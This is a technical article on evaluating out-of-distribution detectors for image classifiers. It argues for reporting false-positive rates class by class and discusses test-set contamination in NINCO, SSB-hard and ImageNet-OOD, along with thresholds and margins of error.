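# Reporting out-of-distribution detection results class by class instead of as one mean false-positive rate

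## What an OOD detector's false-positive rate measures

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects inputs that fall outside a machine-learning model's task. Researchers usually grade it by its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. They usually publish this rate as a single average over several test sets, but they could instead publish a separate rate for each kind of OOD input, such as photographs of donuts or photographs of fur seals.

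A classifier needs the filter because it cannot answer "none of these." An image classifier with 1,000 categories assigns one of them to any picture it receives, often with high probability even when the picture is nonsense. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how such confidence is dangerous in a diagnostic system that encounters an unknown disease and in a self-driving car in an unfamiliar situation, which ought to hand control to a human. When the filter rejects an input, the system may call for human help, move to a safe state or make no prediction, depending on the application, according to *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein,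 2023), which introduced the NINCO test set.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the model's task and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of the classes in the model's training data. Much of the work on images uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, as the ID data. For ImageNet-1K, Bitterwolf and colleagues count a photograph as OOD only if it shows no object from any of the 1,000 categories, even in the background. Many test sets break this rule, a fault known as contamination. An OOD class is a named group of OOD inputs of one kind, such as photographs of donuts. An OOD dataset is a collection used as one test set, and it may contain dozens of OOD classes.

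### From a score to a decision

A detector first reduces each input x to one number, S(x), which should be higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. It then compares that number with a threshold τ:

accept x as ID if S(x) ≥ τ; reject x as OOD if S(x) < τ.

The evaluator sets τ from ID data alone. The procedure is to score a large set of ID test inputs, find the value that 95% of them reach, and fix τ there. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used the highest class probability as the score for two ImageNet classifiers, the threshold came out at 38% for both, so any image whose top probability reached 38% counted as ID. With τ fixed, the evaluator scores the OOD inputs and counts those that get through:

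FPR = (number of OOD inputs with S(x) ≥ τ) / (number of all OOD inputs).

The term "false-positive rate" comes from binary classification, with ID inputs as the positives. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs the detector accepts, which the threshold holds at 95%. A false positive is an unknown input that the detector accepts. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) used this definition in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) repeats it nearly word for word. Common abbreviations are FPR95 and FPR@TPR95.

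A lower FPR is better. A detector that assigned scores at random would have an FPR of 95%, because it would accept 95% of the OOD inputs along with 95% of the ID inputs. The rate does not reflect how common OOD inputs are. If 100 inputs in a stream of 10,000 are OOD and the FPR is 50%, the detector accepts 50 of them and wrongly rejects 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs.

Some authors reverse the labels, so a reader has to check which convention a paper uses. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as the positives. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. *Better than Average* (2026) also counts an ID image flagged as OOD as a false positive. The metrics code in pytorch-ood, a Python library for OOD detection, labels OOD inputs 1 and ID inputs 0 (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*).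 The OpenOOD benchmark, a standard collection of test data and code, switched conventions between versions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, took ID as positive, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, took OOD as positive.

The choice of convention affects class-by-class results. Under the first convention, one threshold serves every OOD class because it comes from the ID data. Under the reversed one, the threshold is set so that the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs being tested. Each class therefore gets its own threshold, and the resulting rates do not describe any single deployable detector. From here on, ID is positive and FPR means the share of OOD inputs accepted, unless noted otherwise.

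### Where the score comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit f_k(x) for class k. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The layer before the last produces a longer list of numbers, the input's features. Six scoring methods recur in the evaluations discussed below, and all of them work on an already trained classifier.

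- **Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the probability of the predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and later methods still measure themselves against it.
- **Max-logit** is the largest logit before the softmax. It keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards: adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.
- **Energy** combines all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(f_k(x)/T), where the temperature T is a constant, for instance 1. ID inputs tend to have low energy, so the score is −E(x). They show one ID image and one OOD image with nearly identical softmax probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, whose energy scores are well apart, 11.19 against 7.11.
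- **ReAct with energy** clips the features before computing the energy. Any value above a limit c is cut down to c, and *ReAct* (2021) sets c at a percentile of the values seen on ID data, for example the 90th. The clipping is meant to trim unusually large activations on OOD inputs while leaving ID inputs mostly alone.
- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest ID class, in units that allow for how the training features spread in each direction. A short distance gives a high score.
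- **ViM** (virtual-logit matching) finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures how much of a new input's feature vector falls outside them. It combines that remainder with the logits.

MSP and the energy score are not new, but they are still in use. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) lists both among the existing methods, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests the energy score on plant disease classifiers.

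### AUROC

The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR as τ sweeps over all its values, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the positive and negative labels and flipping the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged. This makes it safer than the FPR to compare across papers.

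FPR and AUROC can rank detectors differently. Liu and colleagues compared MSP and energy on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With images of textures as the OOD dataset, energy had a better FPR at the 95% setting (52.79% against 59.28%) but a worse AUROC, which covers all settings (85.22% against 88.50%). The same happened with house numbers as the OOD dataset. An evaluator who will run the detector at a fixed acceptance rate should look at the FPR at that rate.

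### Three averages from one set of results

Anyone who tests a detector on more than one OOD class has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose we test a detector on two OOD datasets, one containing two kinds of food and the other containing only deserts.

| OOD dataset | OOD class | Images | Accepted as ID | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Donuts | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Food | Spring rolls | 300 | 30 | 10% |
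| Scenes | Deserts | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |

The **pooled FPR** is the share of all images that were accepted, 200 out of 2,000, or 10%. The **dataset-mean FPR** is the average of the rates for the two datasets, 30% for food (120 out of 400) and 5% for scenes, which is 17.5%. The **class-mean FPR** is the average of the three class rates, 90%, 10% and 5%, which is 35%.

All three figures are weighted averages of the same detector's class rates, and only the weights differ. None of them shows that the detector failed to flag nine in ten donut pictures. Donuts carry 5% of the weight in the pooled figure, 12.5% in the dataset mean and a third in the class mean. Their weight in the pooled figure depends on how many donut pictures were collected, and their weight in the dataset mean also depends on how the pictures were sorted into datasets. The class mean removes the effect of collection size, but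 it still depends on how the classes are defined. For example, splitting deserts into sandy and rocky ones would lower it.

The choice causes discrepancies in practice. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues report class means for it. The pytorch-ood page *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco* warns that metrics computed over the whole dataset at once will therefore differ slightly from the published ones. The gap is much larger in the invented example, where the hardest class is also the smallest and the class mean is three and a half times the pooled rate.

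### How the single average took over

The earliest papers reported results separately for each OOD dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave each dataset its own row and added a row labelled "All" for the pooled images. For their digit classifier, the AUROC ranged from 85% on letters in printed typefaces to 99% on uniform noise, and was 91% for the pool. Liang and colleagues also gave each dataset its own row but reported no average. When they applied their method to one 100-class classifier, the FPR was 0.2% on Gaussian noise and 49.5% on a set of scene photographs.

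By 2018, averages had become more prominent than results for individual datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues tested about twice as many OOD datasets as most papers of the time, and put averaged results in the main tables and individual datasets in an appendix. Two years later, Liu and colleagues put the average in their abstract, reporting that energy cut the average FPR over six OOD datasets on CIFAR-10 by 18.03 percentage points compared with MSP, from 51.04% to 33.01%.

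Their full table lists all six datasets. Under the energy score, the FPR ranged from 8.26% to 52.79%, and the improvement over MSP ranged from about 6 to about 25 percentage points. Two of the six datasets are versions of the same scene collection, LSUN, one cropped and one shrunk, so LSUN makes up a third of the average. Counting it once, at the mean of its two rates, would raise the average from 33.0% to 36.0%. Energy would still compare favorably with MSP, since it had the lower FPR on every dataset, but the average depends partly on which datasets were included.

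Yang and colleagues built OpenOOD partly because researchers could choose which OOD datasets to test on. They complain that some researchers had reported results only on datasets where their methods did well, and they note that a method's performance normally varies a lot from one OOD dataset to another. OpenOOD therefore uses a fixed list of datasets, divided into two groups. Near-OOD datasets differ from the ID data only in what the pictures show, while far-OOD datasets also differ clearly in style. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories, and Tiny ImageNet, a set of downsized photographs of objects. The far group includes handwritten digits, textures and scenes.

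Zhang and colleagues kept the two groups in version 1.5, made AUROC averaged over the datasets in each group the main result, and put the figures for single datasets in an online table. Reporting the groups separately can show differences that a single average would hide. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, a standard image network, ViM beats MSP on far-OOD data, with an AUROC of 92.68% against 85.23%, but loses to it on near-OOD data, with 72.08% against 76.02%.

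Zhang and colleagues assigned datasets to the near and far groups for ImageNet-1K by how difficult they were for detectors, because the thousand categories in ImageNet-1K make distance hard to measure. The near group is therefore harder by construction. The groups have also changed between versions. The 2022 version kept iNaturalist, a collection of plant photographs, out of the far group for ImageNet, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes based on that version, lists it as near-OOD. Version 1.5 lists it as far-OOD. Anyone comparing near-OOD averages across papers should check which datasets they include.

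Each group average still combines very different material. The near group for ImageNet-1K contains two datasets, NINCO, with 64 classes, and SSB-hard, with 49,000 images in 980 categories. The published figure averages results within each dataset and then across the two, so it doesn't show how a detector behaves on a single class such as donuts or fur seals.

### The NINCO recommendation

Bitterwolf and colleagues designed NINCO so that evaluators could examine each class separately, and they use the class-mean FPR as an overview. Some of their class-mean FPRs, in percent, are below. The vision transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset related to ImageNet-1K, and the ResNet-50 had no pretraining.

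| Scoring method | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.9 | 72.4 |
| Max-logit | 37.8 | 74.3 |
| Energy | 36.9 | 77.9 |
| ReAct with energy | 38.5 | 97.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 27.5 | 85.9 |
| ViM | 32.6 | 78.6 |

Every method improves on MSP with the first network and does worse than MSP with the second, where ReAct with energy does worse than random guessing. An OOD detector is therefore a scoring method combined with a particular model, so a claim about "Mahalanobis distance" in general means little. Naming the network does not fully specify the detector either. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, ReAct on a ResNet-50 had a slightly higher near-OOD AUROC than MSP. The two teams used differently trained copies of the network, with ImageNet accuracies of 80.4% and 76.2%, which probably explains much of the difference, though the OOD data differed too.

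The best figure in the table, 27.5%, is the lowest mean false-positive rate across classes in the study. The same detector accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often classified as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it classified as bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a single aggregate can hide such outliers, and that for many applications nobody can predict which OOD inputs will appear or how often. Whether an average over such different classes means anything is disputed, but they keep the mean for natural images. For unit tests, which are simple synthetic inputs such as all-black images, they propose pass-or-fail counts.

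They recommend that evaluations "always provide the distribution of results over OOD classes" and "make the individual results available" so that readers can compare detectors on the kinds of OOD input that matter to them.

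## Choosing the OOD classes and checking that they are OOD

A class-by-class evaluation starts from a list of OOD classes, which nobody can draw at random because no catalogue exists of everything a classifier might encounter. Bitterwolf and colleagues say they aimed for NINCO classes that were varied, difficult and free of overlap with the ID classes, rather than choosing them at random.

A statistic over OOD classes describes only the classes chosen. If a detector accepts more than half of the images in 16 of NINCO's 64 classes, it fails on a quarter of that list, but it would not necessarily fail on a quarter of the unknown objects it encounters in use. The class-mean FPR has the same limit, and a standard error that treats the 64 classes as random draws refers to a population that nobody has defined. The FPR for a single class is easier to interpret, because the donut pictures, for example,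 are at least a sample of donut photographs. Comparing two detectors on the same list is also fair, as long as the conclusion is about those classes.

OOD classes can be sampled at random where a catalogue of classes exists. ImageNet-1K-OOD, an older test set, contains 1,000 classes drawn at random from ImageNet-21K after excluding those that overlapped with ImageNet-1K. Statistics over those classes give some information about the rest of the catalogue. However, when Bitterwolf and colleagues looked at the pictures, they found that almost a third showed ID objects.

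### The audit of 400 images per test set

The audit covered twelve test sets, including ImageNet-1K-OOD and counting two versions of Textures separately. 400 random images were taken from each set, and every image was searched for objects from the 1,000 ID classes. Unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample, were left out of the calculation.

| Test set | Contents | Images showing an ID object |
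|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | Species photographed for iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes distant from the ID classes | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the ID classes | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K images, filtered by class | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 360 classes from an older edition of ImageNet | 26.9% |
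| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Images that human labellers judged OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the OOD class is the same as an ID class or a subset of one. For example, Places has "hayfield" where ImageNet-1K has "hay", and SSB has "rainbow lorikeet" where ImageNet-1K has "lorikeet". In incidental contamination, the class is OOD but a particular picture also shows an ID object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a plate beside a table knife. Many of the "striped" pictures in Textures, for example, show zebras.

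Comparing class names catches only some of the categorical cases. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific, and the tree omits many real overlaps. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in WordNet, yet most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are an ID class. Comparing names also can't reveal an ID object in the background of an image.

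The same fault affects object detection, where a model draws boxes around objects and names them. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found people throughout the OOD images of the field's standard benchmark, although "person" was an ID class. They also found dining tables in images whose labels mentioned only the cutlery and the food.

### How contamination distorts the FPR

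The evaluation code counts every accepted image in an OOD dataset as an error, even if accepting it was correct. One of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples is a picture of an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ID class. A vision transformer recognised the pole and accepted the picture, which counted as a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and rejected the picture, which counted as correct. In another picture, of a flying fox with oranges behind it, the transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the picture, which was again counted as a false positive. The ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was below the threshold, so the picture was rejected and the result counted as correct.

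The size of the distortion follows from three quantities. Let p be the share of test images that show an ID object, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and f the share of the genuinely OOD images that it accepts. Then

measured FPR = p · a + (1 − p) · f.

To find out how many unknown inputs get through, a reader needs only f, the share of uncontaminated images that the detector accepts. Suppose 40% of the images in an OOD test set are contaminated with in-distribution objects. Detector A accepts 90% of the contaminated images and 20% of the others, so its measured FPR is 48%. Detector B misses many background objects, so it accepts only 50% of the contaminated images, but it also accepts 40% of the others. Its measured FPR is 44%, so B appears better even though it accepts twice as many unknown inputs.

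A perfect detector would have f = 0 and would accept 95% of the ID images, because the threshold is set to accept that share. If the contaminated images behaved like other ID images, this detector's measured FPR would be about 57% on Places, 54% on Species, 40% on SSB-hard and 2% on iNaturalist plants.

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their samples and measured the FPR again with a vision transformer. On Species, it fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and by 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Contamination had therefore reduced Mahalanobis distance's measured advantage over MSP by about seven points on each dataset. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the apparent false positives contained ID objects.

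Real detectors can score better than a perfect one on such data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on each test set from 21 scoring methods run on EVA02-L, a large and accurate image classifier. The best FPR was 33.1% on SSB-hard and 25.3% on Places, compared with 40% and 57% for a perfect detector. If the audit's shares hold for the full test sets, the best method on each set must have rejected at least a fifth of the SSB-hard images that show ID objects and more than half of those in Places. Some of these rejections may be defensible, because a user might not want a classifier to label a landscape "pole". But under the definition these test sets rely on, they are mistakes that lower the FPR.

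Contamination can distort class-by-class results even more than an average, because categorical overlap contaminates whole classes. The "underwater" class in Places consists mostly of coral reefs and scuba divers, which are both ID classes. A competent detector will accept most of its images as ID, so "underwater" will appear near the top of any list of worst classes. An evaluator should look at the accepted images before reporting a class as a failure.

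### SSB-hard in the OpenOOD average

SSB-hard accounts for half of OpenOOD's near-OOD result for ImageNet-1K, but about two in five of its images show ID objects. By the same reasoning as before, a perfect detector would have a near-OOD FPR of about 20% instead of zero. It could also do no better than chance at separating ordinary ID images from these mislabeled images, because both are ID. Its AUROC would therefore be about 79% on SSB-hard and 90% for the near-OOD group.

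Zhang and colleagues, who maintain OpenOOD, describe NINCO in their related work as a response to noise in earlier datasets and call their own benchmark "inherently complementary" to it. They do not discuss the contamination in SSB-hard, though they take data quality seriously elsewhere. They removed 1,203 overlapping images from one of the CIFAR-10 test sets, and they criticise a rival library for using ImageNet-O. Their reason for including a dataset like SSB-hard is that it comes from the same source as the ID data, so a detector cannot succeed merely by detecting a different style of photograph. That is an advantage, but it does not make the contaminated images OOD.

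Later work has often accepted the labels as given. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested on NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O, and described the categories of all three as disjoint from the ID classes. The documentation for the software library *probly* (2026) describes SSB-hard as having "semantically similar but disjoint classes" and, in the next entry, presents NINCO as a fix for contamination in existing test sets.

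### How Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that a test set cannot be both clean and challenging unless people check the images. Software that could filter out the difficult cases could already do the task being tested.

They began with named classes from existing collections or new web searches. Of the 64 they kept, 35 came from Species, 7 from a food dataset, 4 from a general object collection, 4 from a dataset of nursing-home interiors, 3 from Places and 1 from ImageNet-21K. They collected the other 10 themselves, 2 from iNaturalist and 8 from other websites.

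They first decided whether each candidate class was OOD, using WordNet definitions, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia. Each ImageNet class has several keywords, and they counted a picture as ID if it fit any of them. The orangutan class includes the keyword "orangutan" as well as the Latin name of the Bornean species, so they ruled out the Sumatran orangutan as an OOD class. They allowed the northern elephant seal because, unlike a sea lion, it has no external ears.

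They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. Because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely ID classes beside each image. They removed an image if any part of an ID object was visible or if they could not decide whether one was. They also removed images that did not show the OOD class itself, such as photos of animal tracks and remains, which are common on iNaturalist. This left 5,879 images. The project's code repository, *NINCO* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein), contains examples of individual sorting decisions, a file of results for each class, and 2,715 clean images from the audited test sets.

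Dropping ambiguous pictures makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it means NINCO gives no information about such pictures, which a deployed system will encounter. The transformer's suggestions may also have drawn the reviewers' attention to objects that transformers recognise, so any ID objects the reviewers missed are probably ones that transformers miss too.

One trained person's confident verdict is not enough to establish that an image close to the ID boundary is OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 2,597 images from ImageNet's own validation set that an earlier team of annotators had been unable to assign to any ID class. Two trained annotators checked each image using a written description from a language model, a reverse image search and a list of similar ID classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The annotators confirmed 655 images as OOD, found an ID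 object in 962 and could not decide on 980. The earlier team had marked 474 of the images as definitely outside ImageNet-1K, but 197 of those (42%) turned out to show an ID object.

Their work also shows that the ID data need checking. The evaluator sets the threshold on ID images, but at least 655 of the 50,000 images in the usual validation set are not ID. Rozumnyi and colleagues removed those images and the ambiguous ones before setting their thresholds.

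### What automatic checks can find

Software is useful for a first pass. Montoya and colleagues automatically deleted every image with an overlapping label, then searched the rest by hand for unlabelled objects. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, whose dataset appears below, trained classifiers on part of their data and used them to flag suspicious images in the rest for a person to inspect.

Searching for near-identical images can find photographs that appear in both the ID and OOD datasets. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* that a Places image filed under "igloo" is the same photograph as one in ImageNet's validation set. The two files are aligned and have the same dimensions, and 72.9% of their colour values match exactly. The rest differ only because the files were compressed differently. An evaluation that uses both datasets counts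 this photograph once as ID and once as OOD, so a detector that treats the two copies alike gets one of them wrong. This is one verified case, and De la Jara and colleagues do not estimate how many others there are.

De la Jara and colleagues also tried similarity as a general test. They used features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to measure how closely each OOD image resembled its nearest neighbour among 25,000 ImageNet pictures. They set a cut-off that 95% of other ImageNet pictures passed, and between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images from four popular OOD datasets passed it too. One of the four was iNaturalist, where the manual audit found ID objects in only 2.5% of the images. Evidently, an image can closely resemble an ID picture without containing an ID object, and De la Jara and colleagues warn against reading their figures as contamination rates. They moved to OpenOOD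 v1.5 to avoid known problems with the older datasets, but that benchmark includes SSB-hard.

### ImageNet-OOD and the problem of photographic style

NINCO's images come mostly from outside ImageNet, so a detector might reject one because it looks unlike an ImageNet photograph rather than because the object is new. Researchers call a change in appearance covariate shift and a change in the kind of object semantic shift. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) argue in *ImageNet-OOD* that sets like NINCO may contain hidden covariate shift, and they found that recent detectors respond strongly to it. In one demonstration, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but sharply lowered the image's ViM and ReAct scores.

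ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21K. It excludes every ID class and all the classes above and below it in the WordNet tree. It also excludes all living things, because WordNet classifies organisms inconsistently. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not above "cattle" in the tree. Selecting the remaining classes that people could tell apart from the ID classes by eye took 20 hours and eliminated pairs such as viola and violin. A final review of the images took 6 hours, or less than a second per image, so some incidental objects have probably survived.

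Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, raise the further objection that many modern classifiers are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so they may have been trained on the images in ImageNet-OOD. This would make their detectors look better than they are. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for a related effect in NINCO and found that pretraining helped about equally on classes that also occur in ImageNet-21K and classes that do not. This is mildly reassuring, but sharing a class name with the pretraining data is a weaker form of exposure than sharing the images.

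The best of Rozumnyi and colleagues' 21 methods on EVA02-L had an FPR of 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. We would expect a larger gap if differences in photographic style made NINCO much easier, although the two sets also contain different objects. On their own 655 images, which come from inside ImageNet, the best FPR was 65.0%. But they chose images that people had already mistaken for ID objects, so we cannot attribute the high FPR to matching style alone.

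### Class size, difficulty and number of images

An evaluator who builds a new set should make each class narrow enough that its images are likely to fail for the same reason. "Galápagos fur seal" is a useful class because its failures have an obvious explanation, the resemblance to sea lions. A "marine mammals" class would mix those failures with easy cases. But very narrow classes contain too few images each. Rozumnyi and colleagues' 655 images cover 522 classes, so most classes have only one image, and a class-level FPR is impossible. They can still report results by group, because they recorded which images show a close relative of an ID class, such as a different breed of dog. An evaluator who labels images narrowly can still combine the classes into broader groups later.

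The evaluator also has to decide how to mix hard and easy classes, because adding either kind can raise or lower the class mean. ICONIC-444 sets its difficulty levels by object type. Krumpl and colleagues photographed food and other small items falling through an industrial sorting machine, and collected 3.1 million images in 444 classes. Their wheat task uses 12 varieties of wheat as the ID classes, the other 375 food classes as near-OOD, and 51 non-food classes, including glass and stones, as far-OOD. An "extreme" group comes from unrelated public datasets, and a final group is synthetic. Defining the levels in advance avoids the circularity of OpenOOD's groups for ImageNet-1K, but the levels are still broad, because the near group for wheat includes other grains as well as sweets and snacks.

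The sorting machine also made it easier to prevent contamination. The team ran one class at a time, cleaned the machine between runs and photographed each object only once. They could do this because they chose classes that were small, clearly distinct and available in bulk. Few other applications allow that much control, and results on grains against a uniform blue background may not hold for street scenes.

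The number of images in a class determines how precisely its FPR can be measured. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that the standard error of an FPR measured on n images is at most 1/(2√n). About 100 images are therefore enough for a 95% margin of error of 10 percentage points, and about 400 for 5 points. NINCO averages 92 images per class, ImageNet-OOD averages 50, and ICONIC-444's near and far groups have 500. For a new set of limited size, fewer classes with 100 clean images each are usually better than many classes with 20, unless the aim is only to find which kinds of input deserve a closer look.

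### The objection that the list reflects its authors' taste

Rozumnyi and colleagues complain that the builders of OOD test sets often define the classes arbitrarily. The two main hand-checked sets support this, since at least 37 of NINCO's 64 classes are species of living things, while ImageNet-OOD contains no living things. Both teams had sensible reasons for their choices, but a detector that is weak on animals will look worse on NINCO than on ImageNet-OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues also looked for challenging classes for NINCO, so a high mean false-positive rate on it partly reflects their success in finding them.

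Bitterwolf and colleagues reply that no neutral list is available and that readers who have the result for every class can make their own selection. Someone building a food-sorting system can look at the donuts and spaghetti and ignore the seals. The researchers also repeated their evaluation on the cleaned samples from eleven older test sets that other people had assembled. The results varied from set to set, but the overall conclusions about methods and models were similar to those from NINCO. This suggests that the broad findings do not depend on one team's choices, though any particular class mean could still differ on another list.

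Rozumnyi and colleagues used whatever had been included in ImageNet by mistake instead of choosing classes themselves. This removes personal taste from the selection, but it fills the test set with objects that people confuse with ID classes and leaves out everything else. An evaluator can make the influence of taste easier to judge by writing down the inclusion rule before running any detector and publishing the rejected classes along with the chosen ones.

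## Computing an FPR for each class and its margin of error

Once the list of OOD classes is settled, the calculation itself is short.

1. Take ID images that the model did not train on and compute S(x) for each.
2. Set τ at the value that 95% of those scores reach. With 50,000 images, τ is the 2,501st lowest score.
3. Record τ, the number of ID images, and the share of them that score at least τ. Tied scores can push that share above 95%.
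4. Score every OOD image with the same model and the same image preprocessing, and keep its class label.
5. For each OOD class k, count its images, n_k, and the accepted ones, a_k, which are those with S(x) ≥ τ. The FPR of the class is a_k / n_k.
6. Save a_k and n_k for every class and, if possible, the score of every image.

The counts are worth saving because a rate alone doesn't show how many images it is based on. With a vision transformer and Mahalanobis distance, Bitterwolf and colleagues report an FPR of 3.0% for both the dusky flathead, a fish, and *M. wesenbergii*, a cyanobacterium. The class sizes in their appendix imply 3 accepted images out of 100 for the fish and 1 out of 33 for the cyanobacterium. Readers can also use the counts to merge classes or compute the pooled FPR, and they can use saved scores to try another threshold.

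### One threshold for every OOD class

The threshold must stay the same for every OOD class, because a deployed system receives pictures without class labels and so cannot apply a separate threshold to donuts.

A threshold can depend on the classifier's own prediction, because the system knows that prediction when it decides whether to reject an input. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) propose one threshold for each predicted ID class. They found that a single threshold rejects some ID classes much more often than others, so the overall acceptance rate drifts from 95% when the mix of ID classes changes, by about one percentage point in one of their simulations. An evaluator who adopts their scheme should still fix all the thresholds from ID data and then apply the same ones to every OOD class. The scheme also needs plenty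 of ID data. ImageNet's validation set has only about 50 images per class, and the acceptance rate of a threshold set on 50 images has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

### Error in the threshold

Even a single threshold depends on the sample of ID images used to set it, so the share of all ID inputs it accepts is only close to 95%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, use a known result that this share follows a beta distribution, which depends only on the target rate and the number of ID images in the sample. They checked this on 53 separate sets of 10,000 house-number images, and the spread of the realised rates closely matched the theory.

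The standard error of the acceptance rate is about √(0.05 × 0.95 / n) for a 95% target and n ID images. That is 0.1 percentage points with 50,000 images, 0.2 with 10,000 and 0.7 with 1,000. An evaluator who aims for 95% with 1,000 ID images will usually get an acceptance rate between 93.6% and 96.4%.

The effect on an OOD class depends on how many of its scores lie near τ. For a small error,

change in the class's FPR ≈ change in the ID acceptance rate × g_k(τ) / g_ID(τ),

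where g_k and g_ID are the densities of the class's scores and of the ID scores at the threshold. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread. For a class with an FPR of 50%, the ratio is about 3.9, so an error of 1.35 points in the acceptance rate moves the FPR by about 5 points. A class with an FPR of 3% moves by less than one point.

The ratio is never negative, so the class results all move in the same direction. If τ is too low, the measured FPR for every class is at or above its correct value. Averaging over more classes would cancel independent errors in the separate classes, but it does not cancel this shared error. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how a shared ID sample can mislead in outlier tests that compare many new inputs with one reference sample of size n. The correlation between the results for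 any two ID inputs is only 1/(n + 2), but these correlations add up over many inputs. In large samples with three times as many new inputs as reference inputs, a combined test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

Novello and colleagues propose corrected metrics that allow for the chance that the ID sample is unrepresentative. The correction often lowers AUROC on OpenOOD by more than one point. For MSP on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, for example, AUROC falls from 87.68% to 86.56%. The correction does not allow for the limited number of OOD images, which needs its own margin of error. An evaluator who has saved the scores can also measure threshold error directly by redrawing the ID images with replacement, recomputing τ and each class's FPR, and repeating this about a thousand times.

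None of this corrects for mislabelled ID images, such as the 655 in ImageNet's validation set that are really OOD. If a detector rejects 35% of them, they make up 229 of the 2,500 images below the threshold, and the detector accepts 95.4% of the genuine ID images. That 0.4-point bias is about four times the standard error from sampling 50,000 images, so cleaning the ID set reduces the error more than enlarging it does.

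### A margin of error for one class

With τ fixed, each image in a class is either accepted or rejected, so the class FPR is a proportion. The familiar 95% interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when n is small or p is near 0% or 100%. A detector that accepts none of 100 images would get an interval of zero width, even though its true rate may not be zero. For the Galápagos fur seals, the interval would extend past 100%, to 100.8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on testing language models, argues against such intervals for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items, and every class in NINCO is that small.

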